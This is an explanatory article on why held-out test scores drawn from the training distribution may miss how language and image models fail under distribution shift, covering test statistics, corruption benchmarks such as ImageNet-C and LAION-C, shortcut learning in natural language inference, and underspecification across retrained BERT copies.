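# Whether held-out data from the training distribution can reveal how language models fail to generalise

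## What a held-out test measures

A held-out test scores a machine-learning model on examples that its developers kept out of training but drew from the same source as the training data. It is the standard check on whether a model has learned a general rule or has only memorised its training examples. The test does not include inputs from other sources, which models often receive in use. Researchers call this change in inputs distribution shift. Image classifiers with excellent held-out scores lose accuracy on blurred, noisy or dark pictures, for example. Language models, which produce text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of it, receive a far wider range of inputs than image classifiers do, and researchers disagree about whether a held-out test can warn of their failures. What the test measures is less disputed because it follows from elementary statistics.

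### Training, splitting and the unseen test

Training adjusts the numbers inside a model, called parameters, until the model's outputs fit a collection of examples. In the simplest case, each example pairs an input with its correct answer, called a label, such as a photograph with the word "cat" or a product review with the word "positive". A model that fits these examples well may still do badly on new ones. *Generalization in Classification*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, describes a model that memorises every training image on the first pass and afterwards looks up the stored label. Its training accuracy is perfect, but it may do no better than random guessing on new images.

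Developers shuffle the data, train the model on one part and score it on the other. Both parts come from the same source and, because the split is random, contain roughly the same mixture of common and rare cases. Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues (2022) report in *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* that for decades researchers on language processing required only that training and test data be different, and usually met that condition with a random split. Much of the field's progress has been measured this way. On the Penn Treebank, a collection of sentences with their grammar marked up, scores for recovering sentence structure rose from a little above 80% in the late 1990s to as much as 96%.

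Developers must not train on the test examples or use them to make development decisions. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide for biomedical and applied researchers, therefore describes a three-way split: training data to set the parameters, validation data to choose between designs and decide when to stop, and test data for the final, frozen model. Any data used to decide when to stop training is development data, whatever developers call it. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the analysis is over.

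Reusing a test set makes its scores less reliable in two ways. First, if each model has an independent 5% chance of a misleading score, the chance of at least one misleading score among twenty models is 64%. Second, a developer who has seen the first model's result uses it to design the second, so the test set is no longer a fresh sample for the second model. Dive into Deep Learning calls this adaptive overfitting.

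### Two distributions and three kinds of shift

Let P stand for the training distribution: the source of the training examples, together with the frequency of each kind of example in it. Let Q stand for the deployment distribution, the same thing for the inputs that the model meets in use. For a trained model f, the error on P is

R_P(f) = the probability that f(x) ≠ y, for an input x and its right answer y drawn at random from P,

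and R_Q(f) is the same probability for a draw from Q. Nobody observes R_P directly. The error rate on a held-out test estimates it, as a poll estimates the opinion of a country. To estimate R_Q in the same way, developers would need labelled examples from Q.

When answers are graded with a score rather than as right or wrong, the average score replaces the error rate. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) uses this setup for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a high reward. If the training and test tasks differ substantially, the average reward can drop by as much as the reward's whole range.

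In covariate shift, P and Q differ only in their inputs, and the right answer to each input stays the same. Dive into Deep Learning's *Environment and Distribution Shift* gives the example of a classifier that learns to tell cats from dogs in photographs and then has to classify cartoons of them. Hupkes and colleagues' review gives a text example, in which a model learns to judge the sentiment of reviews for certain products and then receives reviews of newly released products.

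A second possibility is that how often each answer is correct changes, while the inputs that go with each answer look the same as before. Developers might train an image classifier on a thousand pictures from each of a thousand categories, then use it where some categories are far more common than others. Similarly, they might train a filter on equal numbers of abusive and harmless comments, then use it on a forum where one comment in two hundred is abusive. Many of the comments it flags will be harmless, even if its error rate on each kind of comment is the same as in testing.

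Finally, the right answer for the same input can change. In the textbook's example, a picture classification task changes from separating cats and dogs to separating white and black animals. For text, Hupkes and colleagues give the example of "it doesn't run", which is a complaint in a software review and praise in a mascara review. Naming the product in the input removes much of the difficulty, because the two reviews are then different inputs with different right answers. Stating the task in the prompt helps a language model in a similar way.

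The names for these shifts vary. Dive into Deep Learning calls a change in label frequencies "label shift" and a change in the right answer "concept shift", but the review by Hupkes and colleagues uses "label shift" for a change in the right answer. Several shifts can also happen together.

Without some assumption about how P and Q are related, R_P puts no limit on R_Q. In the textbook's extreme case, the pictures stay the same but the labels "cat" and "dog" are swapped, so a model with 5% error before the change has 95% error after it. A milder change can also raise the error sharply. Suppose a classifier of customer messages has 5% error on P. One percent of the messages in P are voice transcripts without punctuation, and the model gets all of these wrong, along with about 4% of the other messages. If the firm then opens a telephone line and such transcripts become half of the traffic,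 the error rises to 52%, even though the model and the correct label for each message have not changed.

### What the score guarantees

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as random draws from a much larger, unseen population of questions. The standard error measures how much the score typically varies from one randomly drawn test to another. For an accuracy a on n independent questions, it is √(a(1 − a)/n). For 95% accuracy on 10,000 questions, this gives √(0.95 × 0.05/10,000), or 0.22 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors, or about 0.4 points, to each side, so it runs from 94.6% to 95.4%. If developers repeatedly drew new tests, about 95 in 100 intervals built this way would contain the model's true accuracy on P.

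Precision improves with the square root of n, so halving the width of the interval takes four times as many items. For a given n, the interval is widest when the model is right half the time. With 10,000 items, the uncertainty in that case is about one percentage point either way.

Even on P, the guarantee depends on how the developers collected the items. Questions often come in groups, such as several questions about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a standard error of 1.34 points after accounting for the groups, compared with 0.44 from the simple formula. Small tests have a worse problem. *Model validation in machine learning* describes a medical test set of 18 patients, only one of whom has the condition. Getting 17 predictions right gives 94.4% accuracy, but another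 random split of the same data might give 14 right, or 77.8%. The guide therefore recommends reporting counts along with percentages.

None of this arithmetic involves Q. A test of a million items would measure accuracy on P to within 0.04 points, but any conclusion about R_Q would still need a further premise linking the two distributions.

Serious failures are often too rare to appear in a test. Suppose testers look for replies that recommend a lethal dose of a medicine and find none in n items. If the true rate on P is r, the chance of finding none is (1 − r)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when r is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3. Testers can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below 3/n. Drug-safety specialists use this result, called the rule of three, for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating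 safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

If a model passes all 10,000 test items, the bound on its failure rate is 3 in 10,000. A service that answers ten million messages a day could meet that bound and still fail 3,000 times a day. The bound also assumes that the testers would recognise a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a methods paper for medical reviewers, warns against reading "zero events detected" as proof that a drug is harmless, and tells reviewers to ask how thorough the search for side effects was. Similarly, an automatic grader that overlooks bad medical advice will record no failures. The 3/n bound applies only to inputs drawn from P, just as a drug trial's results apply only to the kind of patient who took part.

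### Four meanings of "detecting a failure"

Detecting a failure under shift can mean at least four things. The least demanding is knowing that a failure exists, which one bad answer to a real user is enough to show. A developer deciding whether to release a model usually wants to know the size of the failure, meaning R_Q itself or the difference between R_Q and R_P. Someone choosing between models may need only their ranking on Q. An engineer repairing the model needs to know which inputs cause the failure.

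A held-out test can rank models correctly for a new distribution without predicting their accuracy on it. Suppose two models score 95% and 93% on held-out data from the training distribution, P, but 70% and 66% on data from another distribution, Q. The held-out test ranks them correctly but doesn't reveal that each will lose about 25 points. Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* reports a similar pattern in image classifiers. The order of models on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, carried over well to many other datasets. It held even when researchers retrained the models from scratch on ImageNot, a dataset they built to be as unlike ImageNet as possible in everything except size. Accuracy figures did not carry over, even between similar datasets.

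A held-out test can also show where a model fails without showing how much its accuracy will fall in deployment. In the example of the customer messages, a held-out test of 10,000 items would contain about a hundred voice transcripts, and the model would get all of them wrong. The overall score of 95% would not reveal this weakness. A developer who sorted the errors by type of message would find it before the telephone line opened, but would not know how far accuracy would fall afterwards. If transcripts had made up only one message in 100,000 on P, there would be about a 90% chance that the test contained none, in which case sorting the errors would not have revealed the weakness.

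### Which training distribution?

For a photograph classifier, P is a single collection of pictures. A language model is trained in several stages, each with its own data, so "the training distribution" can mean the data from any of these stages.

The first and largest stage of training is pretraining, in which the model learns to predict text from an enormous, loosely filtered collection. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of openly documented models, describes pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), followed by 100 billion tokens of more specialised material and then 50 or 100 billion to adapt the model to long documents. Later stages, together called post-training, turn this text predictor into an assistant. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, distinguishes these stages by their training data. Supervised fine-tuning uses model answers to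 prompts, while preference optimisation uses judgements about which of two answers is better. Developers may add reinforcement learning on tasks such as programming problems, where a program can check the result.

Each stage of training allows its own held-out test: unseen documents for pretraining, unseen prompts for fine-tuning, unseen pairs of answers for a preference model, and unseen tasks for reinforcement learning. Data held out from one stage may still have been used in another. Suppose a firm fine-tunes a model on its support conversations but sets a tenth of them aside for testing. Those conversations are held out from fine-tuning, but if the firm once published them on its website, the pretraining text may already include them, a problem known as contamination.

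Conversely, a test can lie outside the data of a late training stage while its relation to the pretraining data is unknown. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) reports on reinforcement learning that targeted 20 tasks from a suite of 199. The paper counts the other 179 as out of distribution because they belong to task families that contributed nothing to the reinforcement-learning data. The share of these tasks solved in a single attempt rose from 54.34% to 62.92%. This is evidence of transfer beyond the reinforcement-learning tasks, but it does not show whether the model had read about similar tasks during pretraining.

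Researchers often leave that question unexamined. Hupkes and colleagues classified 619 experiments from 449 papers and found that a growing share assumed a difference between training and test data without checking for one. They suspect the main cause is the use of very large training datasets, many of them not public. In post-training, some difference between P and Q is intentional. Developers train on a curated set of tasks and expect the gains to carry over to what *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies* (2026) describes as a broader and qualitatively different range of uses.

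The value of a held-out score therefore depends on how P is assumed to relate to Q, and there are three competing views. The first is that a test drawn only from P cannot reveal failures under shift, because models with equal scores on P may behave quite differently on Q. The second is that accuracy on P and accuracy on Q rise together so regularly across models that a held-out score can be used to predict accuracy on Q. The third is that developers should draw the test from real use, so that it directly samples Q or something close to it.

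## Image classifiers on blurred, noisy and dark pictures

All three views draw on experiments with photographs. A researcher can blur or darken a photograph by an exact amount without making its label wrong, because a blurred photograph of a cat still shows a cat. Researchers call such an alteration a corruption. Corruptions make covariate shift easy to study because P is a set of clean photographs and Q is the same set after corruption, so nobody has to label Q again.

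The first experiments described here date from 2018 to 2020 and used neural networks trained on all or part of ImageNet. Their error rates are out of date, since models trained on pictures from across the web now do much better on the same corruptions, though it is less clear why.

### People and networks on the same pictures

Geirhos, Medina Temme and colleagues (2018), in *Generalisation in humans and deep neural networks*, showed distorted pictures to people and to three image classifiers. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second, followed by a patch of noise, and then clicked on one of 16 categories, such as dog, car or chair. The short exposure made the comparison fairer, because these networks pass a picture through their layers only once, while a human brain can go back over what it has seen.

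Twelve experiments, each testing a different distortion, produced 82,880 human trials. People and networks did about equally well on greyscale pictures and on pictures with swapped colours. People did better on the other ten distortions, narrowly for low contrast and by more for noise, blur and rotation. People spread their answers fairly evenly over the categories even when they could make out little, but the network ResNet-152 labelled almost every very noisy picture a bottle.

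Geirhos and colleagues then trained new networks from scratch, one for each distortion. Each network beat people by a large margin on the distortion it was trained on, so a held-out test drawn from its training data would have indicated better-than-human vision. On other distortions, the networks did slightly better than a network trained on ordinary pictures in a few cases and worse in others.

The sharpest contrast involved uniform noise, which shifts every pixel by a random amount, and salt-and-pepper noise, which turns random pixels black or white. The two look much alike to a person, although the researchers formally tested people only on uniform noise. A network trained on either kind scored close to chance (6.25% with 16 categories) on the other.

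Training on more kinds of distortion did not solve the problem. Networks trained on eight distortions at once handled all eight well, but they classified only 11% to 14% of pictures correctly on the one kind of noise missing from their training data. A network trained on that noise classified more than 70% correctly, so the noisy pictures still contained enough information to recognise the objects.

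### Fifteen corruptions at five severities

Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, turned such comparisons into a standard test called ImageNet-C. They took ImageNet's validation photographs and applied 15 corruptions by computer program:

- **Noise:** Gaussian, shot and impulse noise, which imitate poor light and electronic faults.
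- **Blur:** defocus, frosted glass, camera motion and zoom.
- **Weather:** snow, frost, fog and changes in brightness.
- **Digital:** changes in contrast, local stretching, pixelation and JPEG compression.

Each of the 15 corruptions has five levels of severity, which makes 75 altered versions of the photographs. Researchers may train a network on any other data, but not on these corruptions.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so Hendrycks and Dietterich divide a network's errors by those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. Let E(f, c, s) be the share of pictures that network f gets wrong under corruption c at severity s. The corruption error is

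CE(f, c) = [E(f, c, 1) + … + E(f, c, 5)] / [the same sum for AlexNet].

A value of 80% means that f makes four errors for every five of AlexNet's. This number rewards a network for being good at recognising objects in general, even if corruption harms it badly. The relative corruption error therefore subtracts the error on clean pictures first:

Relative CE(f, c) = [the sum over s of E(f, c, s) − E_clean(f)] / [the same sum for AlexNet].

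Corruption error and relative corruption error can rank two networks differently, as they do for Gaussian noise. AlexNet misclassified 43.5% of clean pictures and an average of 88.6% across the five levels of noise. ResNet-50, a later network, misclassified 23.9% of clean pictures. Its corruption error was 80%, so it misclassified about 71% of noisy pictures, fewer than AlexNet. But noise added 47 percentage points to its error and only 45 to AlexNet's, so its relative corruption error was 104%.

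The mean corruption error and the relative mean corruption error are averages over all 15 corruptions. The table lists some of the networks in order of clean error.

| Network | Error on clean pictures | Mean corruption error | Relative mean corruption error |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| ResNet-18 | 30.2% | 84.7% | 103.9% |
| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9% | 122.9% |
| DenseNet-121 | 25.6% | 73.4% | 92.8% |
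| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7% | 105.0% |
| ResNeXt-50 | 22.9% | 68.2% | 88.6% |
| DenseNet-161 | 22.9% | 66.4% | 84.6% |

Converted back into plain error rates, the results are 43.5% on clean pictures and about 79% on corrupted ones for AlexNet, and 23.9% and about 61% for ResNet-50. ResNet-50, which came several years later, had error rates nearly 20 points lower on both kinds of picture, but corruption raised its error by about as much, 37 points compared with 35 for AlexNet. Hendrycks and Dietterich concluded that better accuracy explained most of the improvement on corrupted pictures, and that robustness in itself had barely changed between these two networks.

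One attempted remedy, running a noise-removal program on the pictures before ResNet-50 classified them, raised the model's mean corruption error from 76.7% to 82.1%. The program probably stripped fine detail from pictures that had no noise in them, which would have cancelled out the gains on noisy ones. Geirhos and colleagues had seen a similar side effect.

### Darkness and the shape of the decline

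ImageNet-C has no separate corruption for darkness, but Lohn (2020), in *Estimating the Brittleness of AI*, tested darkening along with nine other degradations, including brightening, three kinds of blur, three kinds of noise and black patches over part of the picture. He applied each at ten levels to a thousand randomly chosen ImageNet photographs and ran five networks on the results without retraining.

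The networks differed in how much accuracy they lost and in when they lost it. One network's accuracy could hold steady under mild degradation and then drop, while another's fell from the start. Darkening and brightening produced the clearest differences. VGG-16 and VGG-19 were comparatively stable under both, and InceptionV3 did poorly. Xception's results under these changes were closer to ResNet-50's than to InceptionV3's, although its design is related to InceptionV3's. Under noise, InceptionV3 and Xception were the stable networks, so a network's performance on noisy pictures was a poor guide to its performance on dark ones.

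The type of damage mattered even when the amount was the same. Many small patches scattered over a picture, roughly like falling snow, reduced every network's performance more than one large patch with the same total area.

Lohn's conclusion was fairly optimistic. In his tests, accuracy mostly fell gradually, without the brittleness people often attribute to neural networks, which would make them break as soon as an input went beyond some limit. He considered the rate of decline not so different from that of people, though he ran no human comparison himself. If accuracy falls gradually, a tester could measure it at a few levels of darkness and estimate it at the levels in between, but would still need some darkened pictures to find out how a given network's accuracy declines.

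He was less optimistic about accuracy on clean pictures. The best networks of the time classified between 85% and 90% of ImageNet pictures correctly. A system that classifies ten pictures a second would need an accuracy of about 99.999997% to meet even the least demanding failure rate in aviation software standards. An ordinary held-out test on unaltered pictures was therefore enough to rule these networks out as sole components of such a system.

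### What the clean score told

ResNet-50's error was 23.9% on clean held-out pictures, about 32% under changes in brightness and about 77% under impulse noise. A developer could not have predicted from the clean error how much each corruption would raise it. The comparison with AlexNet also shows that a network with a better clean score did not necessarily lose less accuracy on corrupted pictures.

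Networks with fewer errors on clean pictures usually had fewer on corrupted ones, and a later section examines the claim that this relation is regular enough to use for prediction. But ImageNet-C has important exceptions. DenseNet-121 made more errors than ResNet-50 on clean pictures but fewer on corrupted ones, and so did ResNet-18 compared with VGG-19. A developer who chose between either pair by clean accuracy would have picked the worse network for bad weather or a dirty lens.

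Hendrycks and Dietterich found that larger versions of the same design tended to be more robust, and they expected further gains from size. Wang, Veldhuis and colleagues (2023) later compared designs from early networks to recent large ones in *A Survey on the Robustness of Computer Vision Models against Common Corruptions*. They found, however, that robustness did not necessarily increase with model size or the amount of training data, and that large models gained little robustness for the extra computing they required.

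### When blur is no longer new

ImageNet-C was a test of unfamiliar inputs because ImageNet consists mostly of clear photographs. Developers later began to train on hundreds of millions or billions of pictures from the web with little filtering, and many of them are blurred, grainy or heavily compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, searched LAION-400M, a public collection of this kind, for the names of ImageNet-C's corruptions and related terms, and easily found pictures with the same defects. For a model trained on such a collection, blur and noise belong to P, so ImageNet-C is closer to a held-out test.

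Their replacement, also called LAION-C, contains 131,040 pictures in 16 categories. It uses six artificial distortions, each at five intensities, that they designed to be rare even on the web. Li and colleagues ran 58 vision models on it and included 16 of them in the main comparison. They also tested two general-purpose chatbots from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, on a subset of the pictures. Nineteen students each viewed 600 distorted pictures in a darkened laboratory cabin, for a total of 11,400 trials. They saw each picture for 2.5 seconds and earned a bonus for high scores.

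The table gives the share of pictures classified correctly, averaged over the five intensities. The best model varies by row.

| Distortion | What it does to the picture | Best person | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosaic | Replaces each tile with another picture of similar colour | 58.0% | 53.6% |
| Glitched | Shifts strips sideways and separates the colours | 78.7% | 78.2% |
| Vertical lines | Redraws the picture as short, bent vertical strokes | 55.3% | 58.2% |
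| Luminance checkerboard | Brightens and darkens alternate squares | 63.4% | 98.6% |
| Geometric shapes | Covers the picture with overlapping circles, squares and stars | 40.4% | 81.0% |
| Stickers | Scatters small pieces of other pictures over it | 35.7% | 53.4% |

On the first three distortions, the best models roughly matched the best people, who were still a few points ahead on mosaics. On the other three, the models did much better than people. Across all six, the best model scored 67.5%, compared with 55.2% for the best person and 47.0% for the average person. GPT-4o scored 54.1% and Gemini 1.5 Pro 50.2%. In 2018, by contrast, people had clearly beaten the networks on nearly every distortion. Older designs trained only on ImageNet still did far worse; a version of ResNet-50 scored 19.9%.

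Accuracy on undistorted pictures was again a poor predictor of how much accuracy fell. ViT-H, a large vision transformer, correctly classified 99.8% of undistorted pictures from these 16 categories and 57.3% of the pictures in LAION-C. Two smaller vision transformers scored 85.5% and 85.4% on the ordinary thousand-category ImageNet test, yet one scored 47.1% on LAION-C and the other only 36.4%. The overall rankings on the two tests were still somewhat similar, since the models with the highest ImageNet scores were also the best on LAION-C.

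Even ImageNet-C scores only partly predicted how models ranked on the other test. Among 40 models that did reasonably well on ImageNet-C, the rank correlation between the two tests was 0.66, where 1 would mean an identical order and 0 no relation. About five in six pairs of models ranked in the same order on both tests.

### Better generalisation or more exposure?

A model can score highly on ImageNet-C because it has learned to recognise objects even under corruptions it wasn't trained on, or because its training data contained the same corruptions as the test. Both kinds of model can get the same score, but only the first would cope with a new corruption.

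To check that pictures with their LAION-C distortions could still be classified, Li and colleagues trained ViT-H further on about 336,000 ImageNet pictures with those distortions applied. Its accuracy rose from 45.2% to 80.6% on mosaics and from 51.2% to 93.6% on vertical lines. This showed that the pictures could still be classified, and that familiarity with a distortion can add 35 or 40 points without any general gain in robustness. Researchers had already seen a milder form of this with ImageNet-C. According to Li and colleagues, some training methods that seemed to make networks robust worked only because they altered the training pictures in ways that resembled the test's corruptions.

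LAION-C gets around this problem only if its distortions are new to the models. Li and colleagues offer two measurements as evidence that they are. The first is the Fréchet inception distance, which compares the features a neural network extracts from two collections of pictures. It was about 70 between LAION and LAION-C, against about 40 between LAION and ImageNet-C. The second is model performance. Models that did nearly equally well on ImageNet-C had widely different scores on LAION-C, and most scored lower.

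Neither measurement is conclusive. The distance describes whole collections, so a web collection of billions of pictures could still contain many thousands with a similar effect. The glitch distortion, for example, follows publicly available software from 2020, and people may well have posted pictures made with it. Difficulty is even weaker evidence, because a test can be hard without being unfamiliar. The stickers, for example, cover about two thirds of the object at the lowest intensity and more than 90% at the highest.

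Li and colleagues nevertheless believe that the progress is real. They think the best models now handle unexpected input better and no longer depend on a single visual cue that one distortion could remove. Scores on LAION-C support this better than scores on ImageNet-C could, because nobody has shown that LAION-C's distortions were common in the training data.

Most of the reasons for caution come from the paper itself. When the object was almost entirely covered, some models seem to have classified pictures by the background that was still visible. That works when the backgrounds come from ImageNet, where fish tend to appear with water, but it would not help much with a fish on a kitchen table. Models and people also made mistakes on different pictures. Their agreement scored between about 0 and 0.45, where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means errors on exactly the same pictures.

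Training may also have prepared some models for covered objects. The two best models, from the EVA family, learned partly by filling in hidden patches of pictures, and Li and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for the high scores under stickers and geometric shapes. But two other models trained in a similar way got only about 12% right under geometric shapes, so it can't be the whole explanation.

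A better-controlled test would train the same design twice, once with corrupted pictures in the training data and once without. Geirhos and colleagues could do this in 2018 because they controlled a small training set. With web-scale data, the test would require finding and removing every blurred or noisy picture before an expensive training run. Outsiders cannot do this for a model such as GPT-4o because its training data is not public.

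### Language models that read images

Many language models now accept pictures as well as text, and users send these vision-language models the same kinds of dark and blurry photographs that older classifiers struggled with. *Response Wide Shut?* (2025) reports that the models are fairly robust to many common corruptions. It offers the exposure explanation, that such corruptions are frequent in the training data, as the likely cause but does not test it.

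The most detailed results come from *VLM-RobustBench* (Saxena, Suglia and Minervini, 2026), which tested 11 models with 49 kinds of alteration, most of them at three severities, for 133 settings in total. The models came from four families, and all had open weights and at most 30 billion parameters, so the figures may not hold for larger commercial systems. On MMBench, a multiple-choice test about the content of pictures, strong darkening lowered the average score of the nine models in the main comparison by only 1.6 percentage points. Mild glass blur, which looks far less serious to a person, lowered it by 8.1 points, and turning the picture upside down lowered it by 10.3. The largest losses, up to 34 points, came from a resampling operation that changes a picture's resolution.

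Saxena and colleagues suspect that the cause is how these models process a picture. Most of the models split it into small square patches, and darkening a patch leaves its internal layout intact, while glass blur or resampling scrambles it. The researchers did not test this explanation directly.

The results also complicate Lohn's account of gradual decline. Glass blur did less harm as its severity rose from low to medium to high, so testers who measured only high severity would have underestimated the harm at low severity.

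As with the older networks, models with the same score on clean pictures lost different amounts when the pictures were altered. Qwen3-VL-4B and Molmo2-8B both answered 88.4% of the MMBench questions correctly with clean pictures. Qwen3-VL-4B lost 26.3 points and the larger Molmo2-8B lost 33.9, each under the alteration that lowered its score most. The test had 869 questions, so each clean score is uncertain by about two points either way, which is too little to explain a gap of more than seven points between the losses.

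Other studies disagree about which corruptions matter. Saxena and colleagues found JPEG compression fairly harmless, but *Evaluating Robustness of Vision-Language Models Under Noisy Conditions* (Velayuthan and Tavakkoli, 2025) found that compression and motion blur sharply degraded every model tested. Its tasks included writing captions, which may depend more on fine detail than answering multiple-choice questions does. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (Erol, 2026) found that moderate blur lowered two models' scores by only three points each. It used just 100 pictures, all of which both models had already classified or described correctly, so the pictures may have been unusually easy. Erol also cites a larger benchmark, with 14 corruptions across seven test sets, in which accuracy and robustness were only weakly related.

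Unlike image classifiers, vision-language models can sometimes answer from the wording of the question alone. Saxena and colleagues measured this by removing the pictures. Accuracy fell by an average of 46.7 points on MMBench, but by only 11.9 on MMMU-Pro, a test of university-level reasoning. If a model barely uses the pictures, blurring them will hardly affect its accuracy. On MMMU-Pro, Qwen3-VL-4B scored about half a point higher on average with altered pictures than with clean ones, a difference well within sampling error. This stability is not evidence that the model processes altered pictures well, since it lost only seven points with no pictures at all.

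## The view that held-out tests cannot see failures under shift

In several pairs of image models, both models scored the same on clean pictures but lost different amounts of accuracy on altered ones. People who doubt that a held-out test can reveal failures under shift think this is typical. They base their argument on a short calculation and on experiments in which researchers trained the same language model many times.

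### The disagreement bound

Take two models, f and g, and let D be the set of inputs on which they give different answers. Write P(D) for the probability that a random draw from P falls in D, and Q(D) for the same probability under Q. Then

|R_P(f) − R_P(g)| ≤ P(D) and |R_Q(f) − R_Q(g)| ≤ Q(D).

The two models give the same answers outside D, so their errors there cancel when we subtract one error rate from the other. The difference in error rates is therefore at most the probability of D, and it equals that probability when one model is always right inside D and the other is always wrong. If D is rare under P but common under Q, the two models will have similar error rates on a held-out test but may perform very differently in use.

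Suppose dark photographs make up 0.1% of P and half of Q. Two classifiers differ only on these photographs, which one always gets right and the other always gets wrong. Their error rates differ by 50 percentage points on Q and by 0.1 point on P. A held-out test of 10,000 photographs will contain about ten dark ones, so failing all of them lowers a score from 95% to 94.9%. The 95% confidence interval for such a score extends about 0.4 points either way, four times the loss. The test would need about 190,000 photographs to reduce the standard error to half the loss.

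As with the voice transcripts among the customer messages, sorting the errors would expose the failure. But the developer would have to think of sorting by brightness, and photographs also differ in angle, season, camera and many other ways.

If P contains no dark photographs, sorting cannot help, however large the sample. P(D) is then zero, so both classifiers have the same error on P. Statisticians call the missing condition overlap, which requires every kind of input found in Q to have some chance of appearing in P. A later section deals with an extreme case of this problem, in which a model changes its behaviour whenever it recognises a particular setting.

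### A shortcut in a language task

Researchers have measured a figure close to 0.1% in text. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, studied natural language inference, a task in which a model reads two sentences and labels the pair. The label is entailment if the second sentence must be true when the first is, contradiction if it must be false, and neutral otherwise.

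A model can often get the right answer from a shortcut, a rule that works on P for a reason that may not hold elsewhere. When the task is to judge whether one sentence entails another, one shortcut is to answer "entailment" whenever every word of the second sentence also appears in the first. This works for "The pilot and the cook left" followed by "The cook left", but fails for "The cook thanked the pilot" followed by "The pilot thanked the cook", which contains the same words but reverses who thanked whom.

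MNLI, the standard training set for the task, has 392,702 sentence pairs. McCoy and colleagues found 2,158 pairs that support the word-overlap shortcut and only 261 that contradict it, or 0.07% of the training set. In 133 of those 261, the first sentence contains a negation that the second lacks, so a model could handle them with another shortcut, answering "contradiction" whenever the second sentence drops a negation. If the other 128 are equally rare in MNLI's held-out set of 9,815 pairs, that set contains about three such pairs.

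McCoy and colleagues therefore built a separate test, HANS, with 30,000 pairs generated from sentence templates. It targets word overlap and two narrower shortcuts, which treat the first sentence as implying any unbroken run of its words or any complete grammatical unit within it. Each shortcut gives the right answer on half of its pairs and the wrong one on the other half. They tested four models trained on MNLI, including BERT, a 2018 text model that developers fine-tuned for many language tasks. The models were nearly always right on the first half but mostly scored below 10% on the second, where guessing would give 50%.

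People could judge most of the sentences correctly. Three linguists averaged 97%, and 95 online workers averaged 76%, with almost the same accuracy whichever answer was correct. Most of the models were also capable of the task, since they did very well on HANS after McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 pairs built like those in HANS to the training data. BERT's score on ordinary MNLI pairs rose only from 84.1% to 84.4%, so the held-out score barely changed even though the added data removed most of the failures. The improvement only partly extended to sentence types left out of the added pairs. BERT handled several of these types but got 0% on passive sentences for which the right answer was entailment.

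Selecting models by held-out score can even favour those that rely on shortcuts. *UNMASK* (2026), which presents a method for finding shortcuts in text classifiers, reports that BERT with ordinary fine-tuning scored 84.6% on MNLI but 9.5% on the HANS pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong label. Training designed to counteract the shortcuts gave 83.7% on MNLI and 54.3% on the same HANS pairs, though the HANS score varied widely between runs. A developer who compared only the MNLI scores would have chosen the model with ordinary fine-tuning.

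### One hundred copies of BERT

These comparisons involve different training data or methods. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) kept both the same in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, fine-tuning a single pretrained BERT on MNLI 100 times. The copies differed only in the order of the training examples and the random starting values of a small final layer that turns BERT's output into one of the three answers.

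All 100 copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on the held-out set. That range is narrower than the 95% confidence interval around any one of the scores, which extends about 0.7 points either way. The copies were also fairly consistent on five of the six main categories in HANS, but on the sixth, which contains pairs that contradict the word-overlap shortcut, accuracy ranged from 5% to 55%. The table breaks this category down by sentence type and gives new examples that follow the same patterns.

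| Sentence type | Example of a false inference | Lowest | Mean | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | The cook thanked the pilot → The pilot thanked the cook | 0% | 19% | 66% |
| Prepositional phrase | The cook beside the pilot called the guards → The guards called the pilot | 4% | 41% | 76% |
| Relative clause | The cook called the guard whom the pilots saw → The guard called the pilots | 9% | 33% | 67% |
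| Nouns joined by "and" | The cook saw the pilots and the guards → The pilots saw the guards | 12% | 45% | 72% |
| Passive | The pilot was thanked by the cook → The pilot thanked the cook | 0% | 1% | 4% |

A copy that scored about 84% could therefore fail completely on swapped sentences or get two thirds of them right. No copy did well on swaps, however, and every copy failed on passives. Retraining the model would sometimes have helped with swaps but never with passives.

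The experiment also shows why comparing two models directly on the same test may miss a rare difference. If two classifiers agreed on everything except ten dark photographs, those ten disagreements would be easy to see. But two BERT copies disagreed, on average, on 6.9% of the held-out pairs, which would be 690 items in a test of 10,000. If chance decides which model is right each time, the difference between their scores will typically vary by up to 26 items, so ten extra errors by one model would go unnoticed.

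### Underspecification in other fields

In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call training underspecified if the same procedure can yield many models that score equally on held-out data but behave differently on other data.

They distinguish underspecification from a more familiar problem, in which learning the wrong rule improves accuracy on the training data. In one case they cite, doctors had drawn ink marks around skin lesions that they judged cancerous, and a network learned to rely on the ink. Using the marks would improve any model's accuracy on those pictures, so retraining would probably reproduce the fault. With underspecification, a model could reach the same held-out score without the fault, and whether it does depends on details such as the random seed, which determines a run's starting values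 and the order of its data.

To tell the two causes apart, D'Amour and colleagues retrained models with new random seeds, confirmed that their held-out scores were nearly equal, and then ran stress tests on inputs chosen to expose particular faults. If every model's score had dropped by the same amount, the data could have been the cause, but large differences between models pointed to underspecification.

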